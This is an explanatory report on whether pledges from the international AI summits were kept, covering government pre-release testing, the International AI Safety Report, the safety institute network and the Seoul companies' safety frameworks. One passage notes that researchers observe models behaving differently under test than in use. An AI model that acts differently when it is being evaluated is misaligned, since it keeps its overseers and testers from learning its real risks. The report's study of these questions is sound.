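# Whether international AI summits produce commitments that are kept

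## The AI summits and what counts as keeping a pledge

At the international AI summits, governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have hosted since. At each summit, governments or companies made public promises, which people in the field call "pledges" or "commitments" interchangeably. No law enforces them. Finding out whether a promise was kept takes some research, and it helps to decide first what would count as keeping it.

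| Summit | Hosts | Main documents | Who signed | Main pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration; chair's statement on safety testing | Declaration: 28 countries and the EU. Testing statement: 10 countries, the EU and leading AI companies | Testing of new models before and after release; a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI |
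| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement; Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministerial Statement: 27 countries and the EU. Commitments: 16 companies at first | Companies to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit; governments to work on risk thresholds before it |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission at first; not the US or the UK | A platform for public interest AI; a coalition on sustainable AI |
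| New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration; New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Declaration: 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Commitments: Indian and foreign AI companies | Companies to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems |

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it will test these models for severe risks, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. A *risk threshold* is the level of danger or capability beyond which a model would need extra safeguards or would not be released.

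The signatories changed considerably from one summit to the next. The United States and China both signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. China is not on either list of countries in the Australian government's copy of the Korean texts, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), although the Chinese company Zhipu.ai signed the companies' commitments. The US and the UK refused to sign in Paris, as the Indian news site ThePrint reported, but both then endorsed the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published in full by the Embassy of India in Belgrade.

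Some signatories also join late. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the event, and the news outlet Climate Action later counted 61 countries behind the Paris statement, up from 58 on the original list. Joining late can matter when judging a pledge with a deadline. According to the UK government's official page for the companies' promises, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the list of companies had grown by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. Some of the newcomers may have had far less time than the original sixteen to keep their promises.

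### Voluntary texts and changing hosts

None of these documents is a treaty, but some make firmer commitments than others. In Seoul the companies "undertake" to develop their models in line with commitments they call voluntary, and they accept a deadline. The ministers at the same summit wrote that they "plan to collaborate" on risk thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. That wording is loose, but one can still check whether any proposals appeared in time. In the New Delhi Declaration the governments mostly "take note of" initiatives they describe as voluntary, in places as "voluntary and non-binding", and a pledge to take note is very hard to break.

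The Bletchley testing pledge falls somewhere in the middle. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, records governments' plans to invest in their own capacity to test models, "depending on their circumstances", and to share results with other countries where they can do so safely, securely and appropriately. A government that shared nothing could cite these conditions and claim it had kept the pledge.

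Nobody runs the series as a whole. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, describe an ad hoc process for choosing hosts and a flexible format that lets each host shape the summit's focus, agenda and guest list. They thought this had worked well so far. Heads of government like being able to shape their own summit, and the regular schedule gave the companies in Seoul an obvious deadline, the next summit. They worried that a future host might lack the interest or expertise to continue what an earlier one had started. Their assessment calls for some caution because several of the people involved are close to the process. One co-author, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the scientific report that came out of Bletchley, and former summit organisers contributed to the workshop behind the memo.

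Eighteen months later, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) updated the same memo in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They found that the series still relied on agendas driven by the host and on an ad hoc secretariat, an administrative office that the organisers put together for the occasion. They wanted a more durable arrangement.

The summits' names have changed with their hosts. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", France an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit". The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes a shift in focus from the existential risks of frontier systems at Bletchley to the real-world impact of AI at the New Delhi summit. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Council announced the theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory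 CERN, to carry out its objectives (*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates will then host in 2028, as Swissinfo reported. Neither host is obliged to review what companies promised in Seoul.

### Follow-through, monitoring and durability

*Follow-through* is whether the maker of a pledge did what it promised, and did so by the promised date. The Seoul company commitments are the easiest to test because they specify both an act and a date. In the text archived by AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agree to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the French summit.

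They also agree on what goes into it. A company must set out the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how it chose them and give specific examples. It must also describe what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme case it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories add that it should be possible to assess whether anyone has crossed a threshold. A company can therefore publish on time and still miss most of what it signed up to, so a single verdict of "kept" or "broken" doesn't show whether it failed on timing or content.

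*Monitoring* is any regular check, by the parties or by outsiders, of whether people are carrying out their pledges. The Seoul companies promised to be publicly transparent about implementation, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. They did not name anyone to review this information and report on it, so outsiders took on that work. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, relied on a "Seoul Commitment Tracker" compiled by a civil society group.

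The most careful outside check covers an earlier set of promises, which AI companies made to the White House rather than at a summit. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They searched the public documents of 16 companies up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

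A company scores zero in this scheme when the researchers find no adequate public evidence, so a company with a zero may still have acted. Most of the White House commitments did not oblige companies to publish what they did, and a company might have good security reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The 17% therefore does little to show how secure the weights are, but it is rather strong evidence that the public cannot tell. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the pledges, which included no mechanism for monitoring them or informing the public. The same criticism applies to most of what governments and companies agreed at the summits.

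*Durability* is whether a pledge still holds after the summit, through revisions and changes of government and summit host. A company that rewrites its safety framework has not necessarily broken its word, because the Seoul signatories expected their approaches to evolve and promised to explain the changes in public updates. The test is whether the company explained the change and whether the new version still does what the pledge required.

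Governments are harder to assess because they rarely announce that they have stopped caring about a promise. That a pledge has never been withdrawn is therefore weak evidence that it is being kept. For example, the US government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid the voluntary commitments companies had made to the White House. Those commitments remained on paper under an administration that had not asked for them.

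### Output, outcome and depth

Even if every pledge were kept, the world might change little. A pledge's *output* is what it produces, such as a report, a published policy or a new institute. Its *outcome* is the change in conduct or risk that people hoped the output would bring. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, at Bletchley. The institute's evaluations are outputs, and a developer fixing a dangerous flaw because of one would be an outcome. Outputs are far easier to count, which is probably why so much discussion of the summits considers only them.

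A pledge's *depth* is how much more it requires of its maker than the maker would have done anyway. A company that promises what it already does can keep its word without changing anything. This was partly true of the Seoul pledge. The UK government wrote in its press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, that companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, cited the Preparedness Framework that the company had adopted the year before. The pledge to have a framework therefore required nothing new of OpenAI, although some of the details might have.

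The right baseline isn't obvious, though. In a statement to Parliament, the British government said it had encouraged leading AI companies to publish their safety policies in the run-up to Bletchley. If that pressure worked, some of the policies that already existed in May 2024 were a result of the first summit. The Seoul promise would then look shallow mainly because Bletchley had already led companies to do part of what they promised.

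Nobody can observe depth directly, because nobody can see what a company would have done without the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can judge whether anything changed. Without such reports, outsiders can check whether the company had a policy before it signed, and whether similar companies that did not sign ever wrote one. Evidence that a company gave up something valuable to keep its pledge, such as a release date, would be better than either.

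A shallow pledge still has some value, because it makes it more embarrassing for a company to drop a policy it could otherwise have quietly abandoned. Velasco and colleagues argued in their 2025 memo that the summits had strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies and given the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI something to build on. This seems plausible for shallow pledges as well as demanding ones, but Velasco and colleagues were close to the process and did not compare signatories with companies that never signed.

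### A late, vague and rewritten policy

A hypothetical company pledges in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework by 10 February 2025, but doesn't publish it until June 2025. The document contains a few pages about taking catastrophic risk seriously and a promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" and withhold any model whose risks become "unacceptable", but no thresholds or examples. A year later, the company replaces it with a version that omits the promise to withhold a dangerous model, and doesn't explain why.

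The company published something four months late and left out most of the required content. That is better than publishing nothing, but it falls well short of the commitment it signed.

Compliance can be only partly monitored. Anyone can check the publication date and see that the thresholds are missing, but without thresholds nobody can check whether the company has crossed them. The company is at fault for the vagueness, and the governments that arranged the pledge are at fault for the lack of an official checker.

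The company fails on durability because it dropped the central promise without explanation. If it had used the rewrite to add measurable thresholds and explain why, the revision would have counted in its favour and repaired some of the earlier failure.

A pledge's depth is how much it changes what a company does. If the company had no policy before Seoul, even this poor document is a change, whereas a rival that reissued its old policy on time would do better on follow-through but show no depth. This evidence doesn't show whether either company's models became safer. Showing that would require something like a release that the company delayed because of its framework.

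### How climate summits work

Four AI summits in under three years are too few to show much about which kinds of promise last. Climate diplomacy has a far longer record. It is based on the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a treaty that governments agreed in 1992. The countries that have joined the treaty, known as its "parties", meet every year as the Conference of the Parties (COP) unless they decide otherwise. The Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *What is COP?* lists the thirty-first meeting for 9–20 November 2026 in Antalya, Türkiye.

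The COP is the treaty's supreme decision-making body, and all the parties have a seat. According to the UNFCCC's *Conference of the Parties (COP)*, one of the COP's key tasks is to review the emission inventories and national reports that countries submit, and to assess progress towards the treaty's goal. The AI summits have no built-in monitoring of this kind, no fixed membership and no permanent staff.

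A COP produces two very different kinds of promise. One is the negotiated text, which the parties adopt together, usually at the end. Most of these texts are decisions or statements, but occasionally one is a new treaty, such as the Paris Agreement, adopted at COP21 in 2015. The agreement aims to hold warming well below 2°C, and UNEP, the UN's environment programme, describes it as legally binding. Under it, each country files a national climate plan, officially called a nationally determined contribution, with a target it chooses itself. Countries are legally required to file the plan but not to meet the target.

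The other kind is the coalition pledge, a voluntary promise that a group of countries or companies announces at the summit but outside the negotiated text. Because countries that dislike it can stay away, it can be more ambitious than anything all the parties would accept. However, the treaty's reviews were not designed to check it, and its sponsors may not arrange a check of their own.

The AI summits have produced one close copy of this kind of pledge, the coalition for sustainable AI that France, UNEP and the UN's telecommunications agency launched in Paris. The companies' promises in Seoul and New Delhi are similar, since a willing group made them and no treaty backs them. Coalition pledges are therefore a closer comparison than the Paris Agreement for most of what the AI summits have produced.

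## Bletchley Park, 2023: testing before release and a scientific report

The Bletchley Declaration is hard to break because its signatories affirmed that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", which a government can agree with without doing anything. Who signed it mattered more. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, describes it as the first joint commitment on global AI risk from all the leading AI nations. Hawks in the governing Conservative Party had opposed inviting China, but Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less.

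The more concrete pledges came on the second day, 2 November 2023, when Britain, as chair, issued one statement on testing new models before release and another on a scientific report. Many of the same governments supported both. The report has appeared before or at every summit since, but access to unreleased models has depended on what each company would allow.

### What the testing statement committed anyone to

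The companies at the testing session were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China did not join the testing statement.

According to the UK government's text, participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models against critical national security, safety and societal risks. Governments accepted a growing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models developed in their own countries, in line with their own laws. The tests would check for potentially harmful capabilities before and after deployment. Governments also planned to work towards shared testing methods and, "in due course", shared standards.

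No company promises in the text to hand over a model. The participants didn't settle how early a government should get access, whether the developer should switch off the model's safeguards for the test, or what should happen if testers found something alarming. The only real milestone was for the UK's new AI Safety Institute to build its evaluation process in time for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024.

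Another problem was that the statement gave the main role to the government of the country where a model is developed, and most of the companies present were American. Britain's testing institute had £100 million, far more than its American or EU counterparts according to Ritchie and colleagues, but the companies it most wanted to test answered to the US government.

British ministers described the deal in stronger terms. The UK government's press release presented it as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe. Soon afterwards the chair of a UK Parliament committee asked Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, whether to expect an AI bill that session. Donelan said no, and pointed to the "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing" as part of what the government was doing instead. The government was relying heavily on a statement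 in which no company had agreed to a test.

### Who gave the British institute access

In spring 2024 there were "rumblings" in the technology press that the institute wasn't testing large language models at all, according to an opinion piece in the trade magazine Computing (2024). Yet Britain and the United States had signed a memorandum on 1 April to test them together.

*Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), from Parliament's official record, Hansard, includes the minister's reply to these doubts. On 17 April Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the science and technology committee, asked whether the institute had seen the new models that developers were about to release, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park", and whether developers had changed any models at its request. Donelan answered that the institute was testing models before and after deployment, in line with the agreement, but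 would not say which ones because the information was "highly commercially sensitive". Donelan did not say whether any had been changed, only that the government expected "relevant action" where testers found risks.

In its report that May, Clark's committee remained concerned by suggestions that the institute had been unable to get into some developers' models for pre-release testing, which was meant to be a major part of its work, according to Wired-GOV's summary. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access, according to LBC's *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman*. *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, noted the committee's worry that an institute with no power to compel access might struggle to get it in future too.

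The committee relied on "suggestions" and named no company. Ritchie and colleagues, however, quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said that when testing time came the company gave the institute access to its model, "and they are just instantly running large-scale tests". So by mid-2024 at least one company was giving the institute access and others apparently were not, but outsiders could not tell which companies were refusing. Naming them would have been easy, since it needed no new law, and would have given them something to lose by refusing.

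Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. In January 2025 the new government agreed with the committee that Britain needed AI-specific legislation and said it would shortly consult on binding rules, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Six months later, Ritchie and colleagues wrote that ministers had yet to deliver, possibly because they feared that American companies would take their investment elsewhere.

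### The American agreements

The US government made more progress by signing agreements with individual companies. Its AI Safety Institute, founded around the time of Bletchley, announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* describes these as forerunners of the current agreements. The 2024 agreements were firmer than the joint statement of 2023 because each was with a named company.

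The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release that December. They published their findings on each shortly after the launch. These joint, published tests before release are the clearest cases of governments doing what the Bletchley statement described.

Both institutes then changed their names, but the testing continued. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in a press release of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations,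 some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, which lets testers see what a model can do when it isn't refusing requests.

That is a serious programme, but the figure of 40 includes assessments after release as well as before, and NIST listed neither the models nor the results. The agency also wrote that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", the kind of outcome the Bletchley governments hoped for, but gave no example.

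| Company at the Bletchley session | Agreement with the US government on testing | Published joint UK–US test before release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded version) |
| OpenAI | August 2024, since renegotiated | o1 |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | May 2026 | None |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | None |
| xAI | May 2026 | None |
| Amazon, Inflection AI, Meta, Mistral AI | None named by NIST | None |

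A company in the bottom row has not necessarily refused anything. Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024, so that signatory has largely stopped competing with the others. Mistral is French, so an American agency is not its obvious tester. Meta and Mistral have also published the weights of many of their models, so any government can test those models after release without asking. Testing them before release still requires the company's permission, and no public agreement shows that Amazon or Meta has given it to the US government.

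### Access up to 30 days early

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the White House took a much closer interest in companies' upcoming models. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities. The company can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

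Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as press accounts often say, so the public might get the model later. The draft had asked for up to 90 days. Industry representatives argued that this would slow their products down, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), and the signed version cut it to 30. In the same section, Trump ruled out any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

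PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) likens the scheme to the mandatory requirement that President Biden introduced in 2023 and Trump revoked in January 2025, but the two are only partly alike. Biden required developers of the most advanced systems to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Trump's agencies ask for the model itself, which is more intrusive, but the company may decline.

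Events soon cast doubt on whether a company could really decline. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". OpenAI released the model broadly after the administration gave its approval in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues from these events that the framework is "voluntary" in name only, because every developer has now seen what can happen to a company that displeases the White House.

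The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of this administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. OpenAI might also have agreed to a short delay without any threat. Still, the dates fit the argument well. In 2024 the House of Commons committee worried that a testing body without legal powers would depend on goodwill. Two years later the US government used an existing power under export law against one of the companies that had been most willing to cooperate.

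Little is publicly known about how the framework works. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) in the Taiwanese outlet DIGITIMES. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under freedom-of-information law and obtained 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). In November the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information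 on AI Testing Framework*.

The most important unknown for the Bletchley pledge is whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner (2026) raises this question in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare. He also wrote the think tank's article on licensing, so the two articles represent one critic's view. In 2023 governments planned to share test results with the countries where a company would deploy its model. If the framework bars sharing, the United States has abandoned the planned cooperation while expanding testing. Other signatories are already making their own arrangements. The day before Trump signed the order, the European Commission confirmed a deal with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land.

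It's hard to say how much of this the summit caused. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the order in a series of presidential orders on AI and cybersecurity, and hacking tests cover only part of what the Bletchley participants had in mind. Mythos alone would probably have led to some sort of access scheme. Bletchley's most likely contribution is that the US government already had people with two years' experience testing models when Mythos caused alarm.

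### The scientific report

The other pledge, a modest one, was to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the state of the science, covering the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, according to the summary page of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, chaired the report.

An interim version of the scientific report came out around the Seoul summit in May 2024, six months after Bletchley. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, sent the final report to Parliament's science committee in a letter on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit (Kyle (2025)). Bengio's team published two shorter updates during 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. The second full edition came out in early February 2026, about two weeks before leaders met in New Delhi. Governments therefore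 had a full edition before both summits, whether or not they used it.

Work on the report also continued after a change of government. Labour took office between the interim and final versions, and Kyle, who in opposition had criticised Sunak for inaction after Bletchley, delivered the final version as minister.

Losing US support was a harder test for the report. The Commerce Department was named on the 2025 edition, but American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition and then declined to back the final version, as Bengio confirmed. They have not explained why. They may have objected to the content, or the decision may be part of the administration's wider withdrawal from international bodies and agreements, since the US had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. Bengio wanted as broad a consensus as possible, but the lack of US endorsement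 did not delay the report.

According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each nominated a member of the expert advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts "had full discretion over the report's content", so no government could block a passage it disliked.

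The report's effect is less clear. Bengio thinks it has helped to move the debate from opinion and theory towards "a much more mature discussion", but he chairs the project he is judging. Researchers now see models that behave differently under test than in use, and they have traced some of this to the models' written reasoning. Bengio says this difference significantly hampers attempts to estimate risk. Under the testing pledge, a government that gets its 30 days with a model may therefore learn less than the Bletchley participants would have expected.

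### The network of institutes

At Bletchley, governments also planned to develop common testing methods, and most of that work now runs through a network of their AI safety institutes. The network grew out of a statement of intent at the Seoul summit and launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement, published by Canada's industry department as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (ISED, 2024), lists the founding members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. All except Kenya had taken part in the Bletchley testing statement, as had Germany and Italy, which are not members in their own right.

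The founding members described their institutes as technical organisations that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them. A year later, at a meeting in San Diego, they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities. The names of the network and of the British and American institutes no longer include the word "safety".

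The network may have changed more than its name. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which the British institute posted before the New Delhi summit, describes the network's task as strengthening the science behind evaluations. Members have since met in Seoul and produced a best-practice document, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces. This work is useful and close to the shared methodologies that governments planned in 2023, but it concerns how to run a test. Membership gives a country no right to see any company's model, so Kenya or Australia still depends on a developer's consent.

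### Why testing needed permission and the report did not

Britain could deliver most of the scientific report by itself. It commissioned the report and placed the secretariat inside its own AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The report drew on scientific evidence, and the other countries only had to nominate an adviser. Any of them could withdraw without stopping the work, as the United States did.

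Only the developer can provide a model for testing before release. The model is among the company's most valuable secrets, and testing takes time just when the company wants to launch. During the fight over the 2026 order, the industry lobbied against a 90-day wait even though it would have been voluntary, which suggests how much companies value that time. Companies that agree to testing get some benefits, including free expert scrutiny and some goodwill from ministers. But in 2024 a company that refused faced no visible penalty, because the British government would not say which models it had tested.

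Failure to deliver the report would also have been more obvious than failure to test models. Every delegation in Paris would have noticed if Bengio's team had produced nothing by February 2025, but a product launch looks the same to the public whether or not the company skipped a government test.

A fair objection is that the promise to test was harder to keep than the promise to publish a report. A report requires almost nothing of the countries that back it, whereas outside testing requires rich companies to give officials access to their unreleased products, so one would expect testing to take longer. By May 2026, five of the nine companies from the Bletchley session had agreements with the US government, a considerable improvement on 2024. If even one of those tests led a developer to fix a dangerous flaw, it may have done more for safety than three editions of the report. But neither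 CAISI nor the developers have had to show the public such a case.

The report is vulnerable because it depends heavily on Britain. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support the report's development, but that did not oblige any of them to take over the secretariat if a future British government lost interest.

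## Seoul, 2024: the companies' promise to publish safety frameworks

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies' central promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, which opened a little under nine months later, on 10 February 2025. None of the companies at the Bletchley summit, six months before Seoul, had promised to do anything by a particular date.

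### What the companies signed

The copy of the commitments in the policy archive AGORA has eight numbered clauses, in which the companies agree to do the following:

- Clause I: assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training, taking outside evaluations into account.
- Clause II: set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, give reasons and examples, and monitor how close each model is to crossing them. Home governments should have a say, again "as appropriate".
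- Clause III: explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds, including by securing the weights of unreleased models.
- Clause IV: set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, neither develop nor deploy it if they cannot reduce the risk enough.
- Clause V: keep investing in their ability to do all of this.
- Clause VI: give named roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work.
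- Clause VII: tell the public how they are carrying out the earlier clauses, leaving out dangerous or commercially sensitive details, and share more with their home governments.
- Clause VIII: explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and the public help to assess the company's models and its adherence to its framework.

Clause IV is the one that could cost a company a product. The rest mostly cost staff time and some embarrassment.

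The companies also affirmed a list of good practices, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), rewarding outsiders who report flaws and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound. The list covers the same eight subjects as the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. Ten of the eventual twenty Seoul signatories had also signed those, so for them this part of the Seoul text repeated an earlier promise. The new promise at Seoul was to publish a safety framework with thresholds by a set date.

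The definitions limit the commitments to "frontier" models, so a company whose models trail the leaders could argue that it has nothing to assess. That argument works reasonably well for clauses I to IV, but the promise to publish a framework is in the opening paragraph, which has no exemption for companies that are behind. A company with no frontier model could have published one page saying so and explaining what it would do if it built one.

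### Twelve published and eight did not

Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit: Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, according to MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation. The table lists all twenty companies. It includes only documents about severe risks from advanced models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses the same criterion for its list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

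| Company | Home | Signed | First framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | May 2024 | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | US | May 2024 | December 2023 |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | US | May 2024 | May 2024, days before the summit |
| Naver | South Korea | May 2024 | 2024 |
| Magic | US | February 2025 | 2024 |
| Meta | US | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | February 2025 |
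| Cohere | Canada | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | US | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| Amazon | US | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| xAI | US | May 2024 | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 |
| Nvidia | US | February 2025 | By March 2025 |
| IBM | US | May 2024 | None; a summary of its existing AI governance |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | May 2024 | None; a document about AI in consumer devices |
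| Inflection AI | US | May 2024 | None |
| Mistral AI | France | May 2024 | None |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | None |
| Zhipu AI, now Z.ai | China | May 2024 | None |
| MiniMax | China | February 2025 | None |
| 01.AI | China | February 2025 | None |

Ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework by the deadline, or nine if xAI's draft doesn't count. xAI's final version came six months late. The other six original signatories have published nothing that METR counts. Among the companies that joined later, Magic had published a framework before it signed, Nvidia published one around the time it signed, and the two Chinese companies have not kept the promise.

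Few companies that missed the deadline seem to have published a framework later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025 and still twelve that December. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found in November that eight of the twenty signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese companies.

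The evidence for 2026 is less complete. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven of them signed in Seoul, and two of those seven, Mistral and Z.ai, still had no published framework. No tracker seems to have rechecked all twenty signatories since, so a smaller company could have published one unnoticed. The best estimate for late 2026 from public evidence is still that twelve companies have published frameworks and eight have not.

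### Whether the deadline changed anything

Three companies had frameworks before Seoul, so the deadline can't have prompted them. Anthropic's came first, in September 2023, and Google DeepMind's came only days before the summit.

For the others, the dates are fairly good evidence that the pledge mattered. According to an update to Yoshua Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the frameworks that existed by November 2025 dated from that year. Together with METR's March count, this means a cluster of companies published in the first weeks of 2025, around the deadline. It is hard to think of another reason why Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 would finish the same kind of document in the same fortnight.

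A comparison with companies that never signed gives weak support for the same conclusion. DeepSeek and Alibaba, both Chinese, did not sign and have not published frameworks. But the three Chinese companies that did sign haven't published one either, so signing made no visible difference within China.

One reason may be that Chinese companies had a domestic alternative. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, whose language on red-teaming and transparency is similar to Seoul's, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A Chinese developer might reasonably care more about that list than about one kept by the British government, but signing the domestic pledge doesn't release a company from the Seoul one. On the day Z.ai signed in Seoul, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said it was imperative to prioritise robust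 safety measures. In October 2025 he also endorsed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. He seems to take the risks seriously, which makes the missing framework more surprising.

### The companies that published nothing

The eight are a mixed group, and some have better excuses than others.

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and covers AI that runs on consumer electronics, with an emphasis on privacy, reliability and malicious attacks. Samsung regards its duty as done, but on its *AI Ethics* page it cites a different promise, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which it joined at the same summit. IBM described the governance it already had. Neither company is a leader in building the most capable models, so a framework for catastrophic risk might have served little purpose for them, but both signed voluntarily.

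Inflection AI never published a framework. When the UK government announced the commitments, its press release quoted the company's co-founder Reid Hoffman saying that Inflection looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the French summit. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff before the announcement.

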